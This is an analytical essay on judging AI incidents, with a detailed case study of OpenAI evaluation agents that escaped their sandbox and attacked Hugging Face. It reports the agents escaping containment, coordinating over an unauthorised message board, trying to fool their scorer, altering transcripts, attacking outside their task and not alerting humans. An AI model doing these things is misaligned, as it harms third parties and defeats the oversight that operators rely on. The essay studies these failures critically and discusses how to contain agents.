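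A vivid danger can also make people neglect its probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a vivid description of the cancer risk from arsenic in water. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as large. In a second experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of it was 1% or 100%. A reader who pictures an AI agent breaking into a company may react the same way to one incident in 47,000 runs as to one in 470.

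Opinion polls that ask the same question before and after an incident can show how much public worry has changed, but the change may reflect how vivid the story was.

### Changing words for the same events

The words people used in public to describe the 2026 incidents changed within a few months. Most of these words imply something about the cause, and the people who used them usually wanted some consequence to follow from it.

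| Words | Who used them | What they wanted, or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" | Headline writers, from July | A short phrase for an unfamiliar event |
| "Turning point" | Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, 28 July | Oversight of the AI systems that companies use internally |
| "Preventable security mistakes" | Aviv Nahum of Above Security, August | Better basic security, which his industry sells |
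| "Human error" | Irregular, about its own tests | To present the fault as simple to fix |
| "Warning shot" | OpenAI, by September | Slower development of the most powerful systems |
| "Human failure" | The American conservative site Townhall, September | Blame for the engineers, and no expansion of government power |
| "Control incident" | Three US agencies, October | A category for preparing and reporting |

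"Misconfiguration" is a similar explanation to "human error", which Amazon had already used for its 2025 outage. "Misconfiguration" identifies a real fault, but it leaves out how hard the agent had to work to find it.

The largest shift was from seeing agents' behaviour as escaping a test to seeing it as escaping control. The Indian Express observed in September that people had first discussed this kind of behaviour as agents finding ways around safeguards, but were now citing it as evidence that more capable AI may become difficult to control. By then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development, and the newspaper treated the sudden agreement among three rivals as a reason for some scepticism about what had changed.

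New facts justified some of the change. In August, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another, divided up the work and in some cases tried to interfere with their own scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had doubted that capable systems would necessarily escape human control, also revised some of their assumptions. They conceded that companies had neglected basic controls more than the two had expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. Their response was still more careful than moving straight from "rogue" to "loss of control", because they saw little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

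Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge quoted in The Indian Express, objects that "deceptive", "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intention without saying so. Describing what the system did usually avoids this problem. For example, the case file can include "the agent attacked a system outside its task" but not "the agent went rogue".

Molnar, the lawyer who said that companies switch between calling AI autonomous and calling it a tool, also worries that developers will get to define what counts as evidence of danger if the public accepts that only they can understand such powerful technology. Her argument is a reason to distrust a company's alarm, even when it appears to reflect badly on the company.

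The language used to describe AI has kept getting more dramatic. In November, Hindustan Times used the quoted phrase "significant loss of control" in the headline of its report on OpenAI's latest disclosures, which included an agent that wrote scripts to copy email but never ran them. Federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence", so even a routine official notice can make a system sound more capable than the evidence shows.

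### Blaming the machine

Words such as "rogue" may also affect how people divide the blame. In three studies published in 2024, the psychologist Minjoo Joo found that people who saw an AI system as having something like a human mind were more inclined to blame it for wrongdoing. A headline that attributes motives to an agent could therefore make the people who ran it look less responsible.

However, people don't always blame the machine more. In an experiment published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that had. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human.

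Many AI incidents resemble the second kind of crash, with both a fault in the setup and a harmful choice by the model. Readers who find an obvious human mistake may pay too little attention to the model. The comparison is loose because participants were assigning blame for hypothetical car accidents, not estimating ability. It still supports rating practice and capability separately, so that a harsh rating on one doesn't lead the rater to neglect the other.

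### Moltbook, and a reassurance that failed

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, people were sharing posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or discuss hiding their conversations from humans. Some observers took the posts as signs that AI systems were beginning to organise themselves.

Researchers at the security firm Wiz then found that outsiders could read private data in the site's database and change posts. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each, though these figures don't show what share of the posts people wrote. The site didn't check whether a post came from an AI system, so a person could write one and publish it as an agent. A startling post was therefore not proof of what an agent would say unprompted.

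The best-documented fault was poor practice by the people who built the site, although the public alarm was about capability. The sensible capability rating for a viral post was "unknown" until someone established who or what had written it.

Anthropic's July account of its own break-ins could lead to the opposite mistake. Readers reassured that the model stopped attacking a real target would have written too favourable a note on its propensity, because it usually continued the attack in Anthropic's later reruns.

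Both mistakes came from taking text at face value. Moltbook's audience treated posts as evidence of what agents wanted, and Anthropic treated its models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Scepticism about frightening claims would have helped only in the first case, so a rater needs to ask the same questions about reassuring claims as about alarming ones.

### Correctives and their limits

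The most direct way to correct for public mood is to rate practice by what people knew on the day of the incident. The rater lists the documents that existed before then, with their dates, and uses no later ones. For the Irregular evaluations, that list would include OpenAI's o1 system card of 2024 but not the federal guidance of October 2026.

The mock jurors had similar instructions and still judged harshly, so good intentions aren't enough. No known method removes hindsight bias completely, but Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the experiments that did reduce it, participants had to give reasons why things might have turned out differently. A rater can do the same by writing down two or three ways the same test could have ended harmlessly, and what the operator would have had to believe to expect one of them.

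Dated notes also help with memory. Fischhoff describes a study in which students estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they overstated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. Anyone who claims to have predicted an AI incident should be able to show a dated note of the prediction.

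A second corrective is to hide the outcome from one rater. That person reads a description of the task, permissions, safeguards and monitoring, and rates the setup before learning what the agent did. A second rater uses the full file. If the first finds the setup acceptable and the second calls it reckless, they have to identify a fact that justifies the difference.

Blind rating works poorly for famous cases, because almost any qualified rater will recognise the July intrusion from its setup. Removing names helps a little, and so does mixing the case with setups that caused no incident. The person who prepares the description also knows the outcome and may choose the details that now look important. A blind rater cannot use anything the outcome reveals about the case, so the blind rating should be used to check the rating made with knowledge of the outcome, not to replace it.

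Raters should also write down the precautions they would expect, and the earlier systems they will use for comparison, before they read whether experts consider the event a milestone or a blunder. A rater who wants a particular answer can still choose criteria that produce it, but readers can notice this if the rater publishes the criteria with the verdict.

The last corrective is to trace each striking claim to its original source. Townhall's article, for example, relied on a piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which drew on OpenAI's account and METR's assessment, so Townhall's readers get the facts third-hand. One claim in the article is that OpenAI's engineers saw the model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. If true, that would weigh heavily in the practice rating, but the claim should stay marked "potential" until the rater finds it in one of the two original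 reports.

It also claims that the much-publicised 1,200 agents were one model run 1,200 times. Separate runs of one model can still work together, and the investigators reported that these did, so the claim debunks less than it appears to. Finding the source establishes what someone originally said, but the rater still has to decide whether it supports the conclusion, and some claims can be traced only to a company's own unpublished logs.

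### When alarm is evidence

These correctives could make a rater too quick to dismiss public alarm. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that campaigns to raise alarm often do good by overcoming public apathy and starting debate on neglected problems.

Alarm can bring out facts that nobody would otherwise have published. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. According to Curi and colleagues, Anthropic's disclosures then led to a White House reporting mandate in October. The attention improved the record on which both ratings depend, though it did not make the original events any worse.

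It can also come from people who know something the public doesn't. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that their best engineers still didn't know how to prevent one. She had served on OpenAI's board, so she was in a position to hear this. She was also arguing for more oversight of AI companies, and had told a Senate committee in 2024 that it can be very hard to grasp from Washington what the leading companies are trying to do.

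The two parts of Toner's claim affect different ratings. Developers' practice rates worse if they expected an escape, but some of the failure was beyond any operator's skill if nobody knew how to prevent it. Neither part shows that the July models did something new. Toner also calls the intrusion the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out, but her time on the board gives her no special authority on whether it was the first.

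A rater should ask what an alarmed person could have seen, and whether that person would have said the same thing whatever had happened. A warning from an engineer who read the logs and risks their job by speaking deserves considerable weight, even before anyone can confirm it. If a thousand people repeat that warning after reading about it online, they add almost no evidence to the engineer's account.

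## A worked case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The main events are no longer in dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents escaped their sandbox through a service that supplied them with software packages. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in.

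OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI hasn't named. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. Neither OpenAI staff nor an outside attacker told the agents to break into another company, so this was a control incident.

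### What a careful reader could conclude, and when

By 21 July, readers had statements from both companies. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quotes Hugging Face's description of the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI then announced that the agents were its own. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment", a previously unknown flaw in the package service and "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

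These statements supported a suspicion of poor practice. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a hacking test that had some route to other systems, and the victim had noticed the intrusion first. Outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone at OpenAI had seen a warning. As for new capability, only OpenAI claimed that there was an unknown flaw, and the claim also gave the company an excuse.

By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published much more than OpenAI, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Outside researchers could now study the attack, and those who spoke to The Next Web found the techniques old. Their finding was a reason to lower the capability rating.

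The information about OpenAI's practice came from reporters. A newsletter post by thezvi, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes Booth's finding that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters story in which three unnamed sources said that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One of them also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link to the July intrusion, so both claims belonged in the case file as "potential".

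On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's report described agents leaving notes for one another since May, which fits the first Reuters story well. It also described several occasions when staff had seen signs of trouble. The investigators' findings changed the other rating because they described hundreds of agents working together, which neither company had explained in July.

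| Date | Practice rating | Capability rating | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Moderate shortfall to poor, low confidence | Moderate to high, low confidence | First account from OpenAI |
| End of July | Poor, medium confidence | Moderate, low confidence | Reports of missing monitoring; techniques found to be old |
| After 26 August | Poor, high confidence | High, medium confidence | Earlier warnings confirmed; large-scale cooperation between agents |

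OpenAI's description of the model also changed. In July, the company called it "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon use it. In August, the company called it a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Outsiders cannot check either description.

### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The practice rating depends mostly on OpenAI's own timeline, which contains many admissions.

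| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a stepping stone to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
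| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, then rebuilt it with fixes |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual requests inside OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen login details matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Told Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack |

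The incident began with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get online by attacking the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the service, so they could read and write such notes without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the service.

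In late June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to turn the shared login into administrator access. They kept that access for more than a week, until their activity overloaded the service on 4 July.

OpenAI's fixes didn't last long. The first of the July runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website about three hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came more than 11 days after that. On 17 July, before that alert, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

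The response on 19 July was slow as well. Less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's main defence, that the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities, is credible. JFrog, which makes the package software, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs. No operator can patch a flaw that nobody has reported. OpenAI also had network controls as a further barrier, and on 9 July they blocked an agent's first attempt to reach the internet.

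The agent then got around those controls through the package service. Agents had already found one previously unknown flaw in that service by 26 June. A competent operator could have suspected that there might be another without knowing where it was, particularly with the same kind of agents looking for it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about, but kept it connected to agents whose task was to hack.

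After the break-in, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment. This shows that the precaution was possible, but not that the company should have taken it earlier, since people reasonably go to more trouble to prevent an accident after one has happened. OpenAI could also have kept the hacking runs paused while it looked for other ways out of the environment, without redesigning anything.

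OpenAI's second defence is that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet its own responders had connected the message board to an ExploitGym run on 27 June. The practice rating is poor whether or not this information reached the leaders. If it didn't, both statements can be true and the leaders have an excuse, but the company is still at fault because a competent operator passes on warnings of that kind. If it did, the failure was one of judgement.

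The responders deserve some sympathy. Alerts about a hacking test are likely to show hacking, and on 27 June it wasn't obvious that the test would end in another company's servers. The agents might have used up their budgets, the later fixes might have held, or the exposed logins might have expired. It was not absurd to expect one of these harmless outcomes.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, even after a correction for hindsight. Suppose a rater who knows the outcome puts the chance of another escape at 30%. Dividing the odds by 3.5, the larger correction from Fischhoff's experiments, lowers that chance to about 11%. By Learned Hand's formula, a pause that would have prevented the escape was justified if the expected damage from an escape was more than about nine times the cost of the pause. Damage that large seems likely from an intrusion into a company that hosts other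 people's models and data. The 30% is an assumption, though, and a rater who starts with a much lower figure could judge the decision less harshly.

The remaining questions about practice have clearer answers. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already had such monitoring but used it mainly on internal coding work rather than on research runs, where it was needed. OpenAI has some interest in saying that its new monitor works, but the claim also makes its earlier choice look worse.

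OpenAI did better once it had made the connection. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also gave outside investigators over a thousand transcripts. These steps improve the rating for its response, but not for the weeks before it.

### What the agents did that was new

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

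The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments from this coordinator, directly or through others. Agents reserved shared equipment and held back when another agent objected. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages to prove who had written them.

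Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scoring worked. Several agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they stopped. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

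However, the milestones they list come mostly from projects to cheat the benchmark, not from the break-in. OpenAI attributes the main chain of actions inside Hugging Face to one instance of the research model. The investigators describe a more collective effort, in which one agent found working logins and the first way in, a second was the first to run commands on the servers, and hundreds joined them. If a single agent did most of the essential work, the cooperation was new but contributed less to the harm than readers might assume from the headline numbers.

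The agents also often cooperated badly. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. Within a few hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so by the investigators' account the agents could have gotten perfect scores without involving Hugging Face.

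The researchers who considered the techniques old have a good point about the individual steps, since stolen logins and excessive permissions are familiar to any security team. The attack was also noisier than one by an intruder trying to stay hidden. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in two and a half days, and they had already knocked out OpenAI's package service with the volume of their traffic.

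Earlier tests had also shown that models had much of the necessary skill. In the ExploitGym paper of 11 May, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). AISI had reported in April that a model could take over a small simulated company network. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an Epoch AI newsletter, that such benchmarks and expert assessments were enough to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack.

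That expectation lowers the capability rating for the hacking and makes the practice rating worse, because OpenAI had access to the same results and more. But these tests measured what a model did when told to attack a target the testers had supplied. None had shown hundreds of agents, without instructions, setting up a way to communicate, choosing a real company as a target and sharing the work. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. No earlier public case contradicts that claim, though there may be cases that were never detected or made public.

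OpenAI also claims that its agents broke into "hardened production environments", but there is little evidence for "hardened". In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promised that a serious alert would now reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this hadn't always happened. Its servers were real and in daily use, which makes them a better test than a simulation without defenders, but outsiders know too little about their defences to call them hardened.

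The same gap affects the claim about OpenAI's risk thresholds. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts thought the models may have reached a level at which OpenAI's rules called for a pause in development. A single incident could show that the models met the Critical threshold's condition on hardened targets, but only if somebody documented Hugging Face's defences and compared the attack with earlier ones.

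### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

The agents' cheating was linked to the difficulty of their tasks and the size of their reasoning budgets. By OpenAI's count, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to take part when they had a larger budget for reasoning. An agent with an impossible task and days to work on it had time to explore the sandbox, whereas it could have finished an easy task and stopped.

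The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or about 270 to 360, cannot be solved in the intended way. But models have produced a correct answer at some point to all but 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models reached at least 70 of those correct answers in a way the creators didn't intend. In the second case, agents had been getting credit for shortcuts on this benchmark before July.

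OpenAI found that training had rewarded shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no way to do it. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings outside the task more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

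OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both are useful qualities. It had also trained the model during the weeks when the unauthorised message board and internet access were available. The board that staff noticed in late May was therefore not just a missed warning. It may have taught the model part of what it did in July, and OpenAI thinks earlier rewards for improvised communication probably made the idea more obvious. If so, a better response in May could have reduced the model's propensity as well as closed the opening. (No outsider has confirmed this, because the investigators did not study training.)

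So the model's part in the incident is hard to separate from the setup's. Removing the package service would have closed the known route out, whichever model was running. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity on the board. In later experiments, OpenAI also cut such attacks to a small fraction by using the instructions and software from its products. Changing the model might have made a difference too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody can turn those shares into rates without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

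Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the message board and got into Hugging Face's systems. One reproduced a technique that another agent had found and ran code on a server, but the server's controls blocked its attempts to go further. The model that customers were using could therefore do some of this in the same setup, at least after other agents had shown it how.

The choice of denominator also affects estimates of propensity. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it. The first figure is probably low because most agents never looked for the board or never found it. Operators need to know how agents behave when they have a way to attack and other agents alongside them, and the second figure is closer to measuring that.

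### Where the accounts differ or stop

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified the main aim as understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%.

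The difference is less stark than it sounds, because the same analysis found some interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 agents and some interest in solutions or transcripts in 89. The investigators also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Hugging Face became more careful about motive too. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that the company replaced firm language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. Which motive is correct doesn't change the two ratings much, since both are forms of cheating, but the two motives require different fixes. Hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent that already has the answer and wants to disguise how it got it.

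A second disagreement concerns the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. These alterations were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, or one side may have missed something. Wijk and colleagues published their report before seeing OpenAI's. OpenAI had seen theirs but doesn't explain the difference in its own.

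The altered transcripts do not put the main events in doubt. Hugging Face's logs, which OpenAI's agents didn't write, confirm the break-in, and the messages on the board are another record of who was helping whom. The tampering matters more for details, such as whether a particular agent ran the command in its transcript.

The independent investigation also had limits that bear on how much weight it can carry:

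- The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits. OpenAI extended the original two days so that they could fill gaps in the data.
- OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The events of May and the effectiveness of the safeguards were outside their scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so in the text.
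- They couldn't run the research model. Much of their reading was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because nobody could read so much text in the time.

They took no payment from OpenAI, although it supplied the computing for the analysis. They acknowledged that Sol made mistakes that they took some time to notice, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was. This case is a good argument for the federal guidance issued in October, which calls for checks by a model from a different family.

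The most important gap is in the evidence on practice. OpenAI agreed to an investigation of its agents' behaviour but not its staff's. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also examined whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which was a reasonable question with a useful answer. But nobody independent examined who saw the message board in May, whom they told, why the on-call staff let the run continue in June or who approved the restart in July.

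More facts may still emerge. In September, the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* drew attention to a "Wiki Incident" that happened before the break-in and that OpenAI had decided not to disclose. The newsletter presented it as changing how the timeline should be read. If the incident gave OpenAI another clear warning, it adds to the case that OpenAI's practice was poor.

It is also unclear how the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The attack might have gone further if the coordinators had kept running, so its limited damage is weak evidence that either company had it under control.

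### The case for human failure

Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) summarises a September article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which argued that people had caused the incident. According to the article, OpenAI's engineers switched off safeguards, set tasks that no model had solved, left a path to the internet, and let the work continue after seeing signs of trouble. On this view, the incident does not prove that AI is uncontrollable or becoming so.

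Several others had reached similar conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation because she thinks it distracts from OpenAI's failures.

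They are right about an important part of the cause. The attack needed an opening, OpenAI left one, and its staff had several chances to close it. "Perfectly" goes too far, since agents that find unknown flaws might have found another way out of a better sandbox. But a test with no package service and somebody watching would have been much more likely to contain the agents.

The best reply is that a badly designed sandbox doesn't explain why so many agents escaped it. Their instructions limited them to the flaw named in the task, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Whoever designed the sandbox badly is responsible for the escape, but we can still learn something about the agents from it. The human-failure case is therefore strong evidence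 for the practice rating and almost no evidence about the capability rating.

### The case for a major warning

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the three investigators, and the findings she published with Wijk and Greenblatt are the best evidence that the July incident was a major warning. Agents recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't and rarely stopped for that reason. They treated the other agents as a group to which they had obligations, and some gave up their own chances to benefit it. The investigators found three to six cases in the transcripts where an agent considered alerting a person, but none of those agents did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

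Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, a safety measure that fails if the monitor sides with the agents it is watching. The agents in July weren't working as monitors, so the incident doesn't show that a monitor would do this, but it gives developers a reason to test for it.

Others saw a broader warning in the incident. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack and it caused real harm. Toner called the incident a turning point.

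The best reply is based on the circumstances, which OpenAI describes as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Training had also rewarded some of the same habits. The agents mainly tried to deceive an automated scorer, and there were only weak and occasional signs that they tried to fool people. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, wrote that the model wasn't working hard to cover its tracks from the company, which hadn't looked. The agents also had some limits. When one considered emailing a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for data, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

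This reply weakens any claim that the agents had lasting aims of their own or had beaten a serious attempt to control them. It is less convincing as an argument that such behavior is rare. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the models in Irregular's tests also looked elsewhere when their intended targets didn't work. Broken tasks are common in large training runs, as OpenAI admits, and companies are using more agents for longer. The warning therefore holds for weakly contained agents with impossible tasks. It doesn't extend to well-contained agents, because the agents in this incident weren't well contained.

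### How one claim changed in retelling

Townhall writes that OpenAI's engineers "recognized that the model was exploiting the weakness and chose not to intervene". In that passage, "the weakness" is an unknown flaw that opened a path to the internet, and the next sentence is about the attack on Hugging Face. A reader would naturally conclude that staff watched the agents break out towards Hugging Face and did nothing.

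According to OpenAI's report, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July, responders shut down the package service after discovering that agents had taken it over. On 9 July, an agent got onto the internet through a separate flaw in the rebuilt service. OpenAI reports no sign that anyone noticed this before the alert on 19 July.

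The retelling combines the decision in June with the escape in July. In it, the engineers also let the experiment continue "in order to see what it could do", a motive that OpenAI's report doesn't support. The mistake makes the engineers look more reckless and OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, since nobody was in fact watching the escape.

Townhall changes another figure more subtly. It says that about 93% of "the activity" involved tasks no model had solved, but OpenAI's 93% refers to the tasks discussed on the message board, which most of the tens of thousands of agents never used. The case file should now mark the claim about the engineers as false as Townhall states it, and keep the decision of 27 June as known, based on OpenAI's account.

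### The two ratings

| | Practice | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Poor | High, for the unprompted cooperation more than for the hacking |
| Range | Poor throughout for the period before 20 July; better for the response afterwards | Moderate to high |
| Confidence | High | Medium |
| Main reasons | Warnings in May, June and early July; evaluations resumed with the same service; no effective monitoring | Hundreds of agents organised and attacked a real company without instructions; several previously unknown flaws |
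| What would soften or lower it | Records showing that staff had tested the rebuilt service for other ways out before 7 July, or had good evidence on 27 June that the run was contained | An older model doing the same in the same setup, or logs showing that one agent could have done the essential work alone |
| What would confirm it | Messages showing that leaders knew of the internet access in May or June | A rerun in which groups succeed and single agents fail; a specialist's account of Hugging Face's defences |
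| Who holds the evidence | OpenAI, and perhaps the courts or California's attorney general | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

Confidence in the practice rating is high, even though OpenAI is almost the only source, because OpenAI itself admitted the most damaging facts. A company has little reason to falsely claim that it chose not to stop a run. New evidence could show that the failure was worse than it looks, but is unlikely to show that it was much smaller.

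Confidence in the capability rating is lower because the rating depends on the investigators' judgement about what single agents could have done, and the investigators had to rely on an AI system for much of their reading. Someone who counts only the hacking techniques could defend a moderate rating.

The note on propensity should record that agents on the message board joined the attack at a very high rate, in a setup with impossible tasks, large budgets, no blocking safeguards and many other agents already taking part. Readers can't judge how much of that tendency is due to the research model unless OpenAI discloses how many agents of each model it launched, how many found the board and how many of those left it alone.
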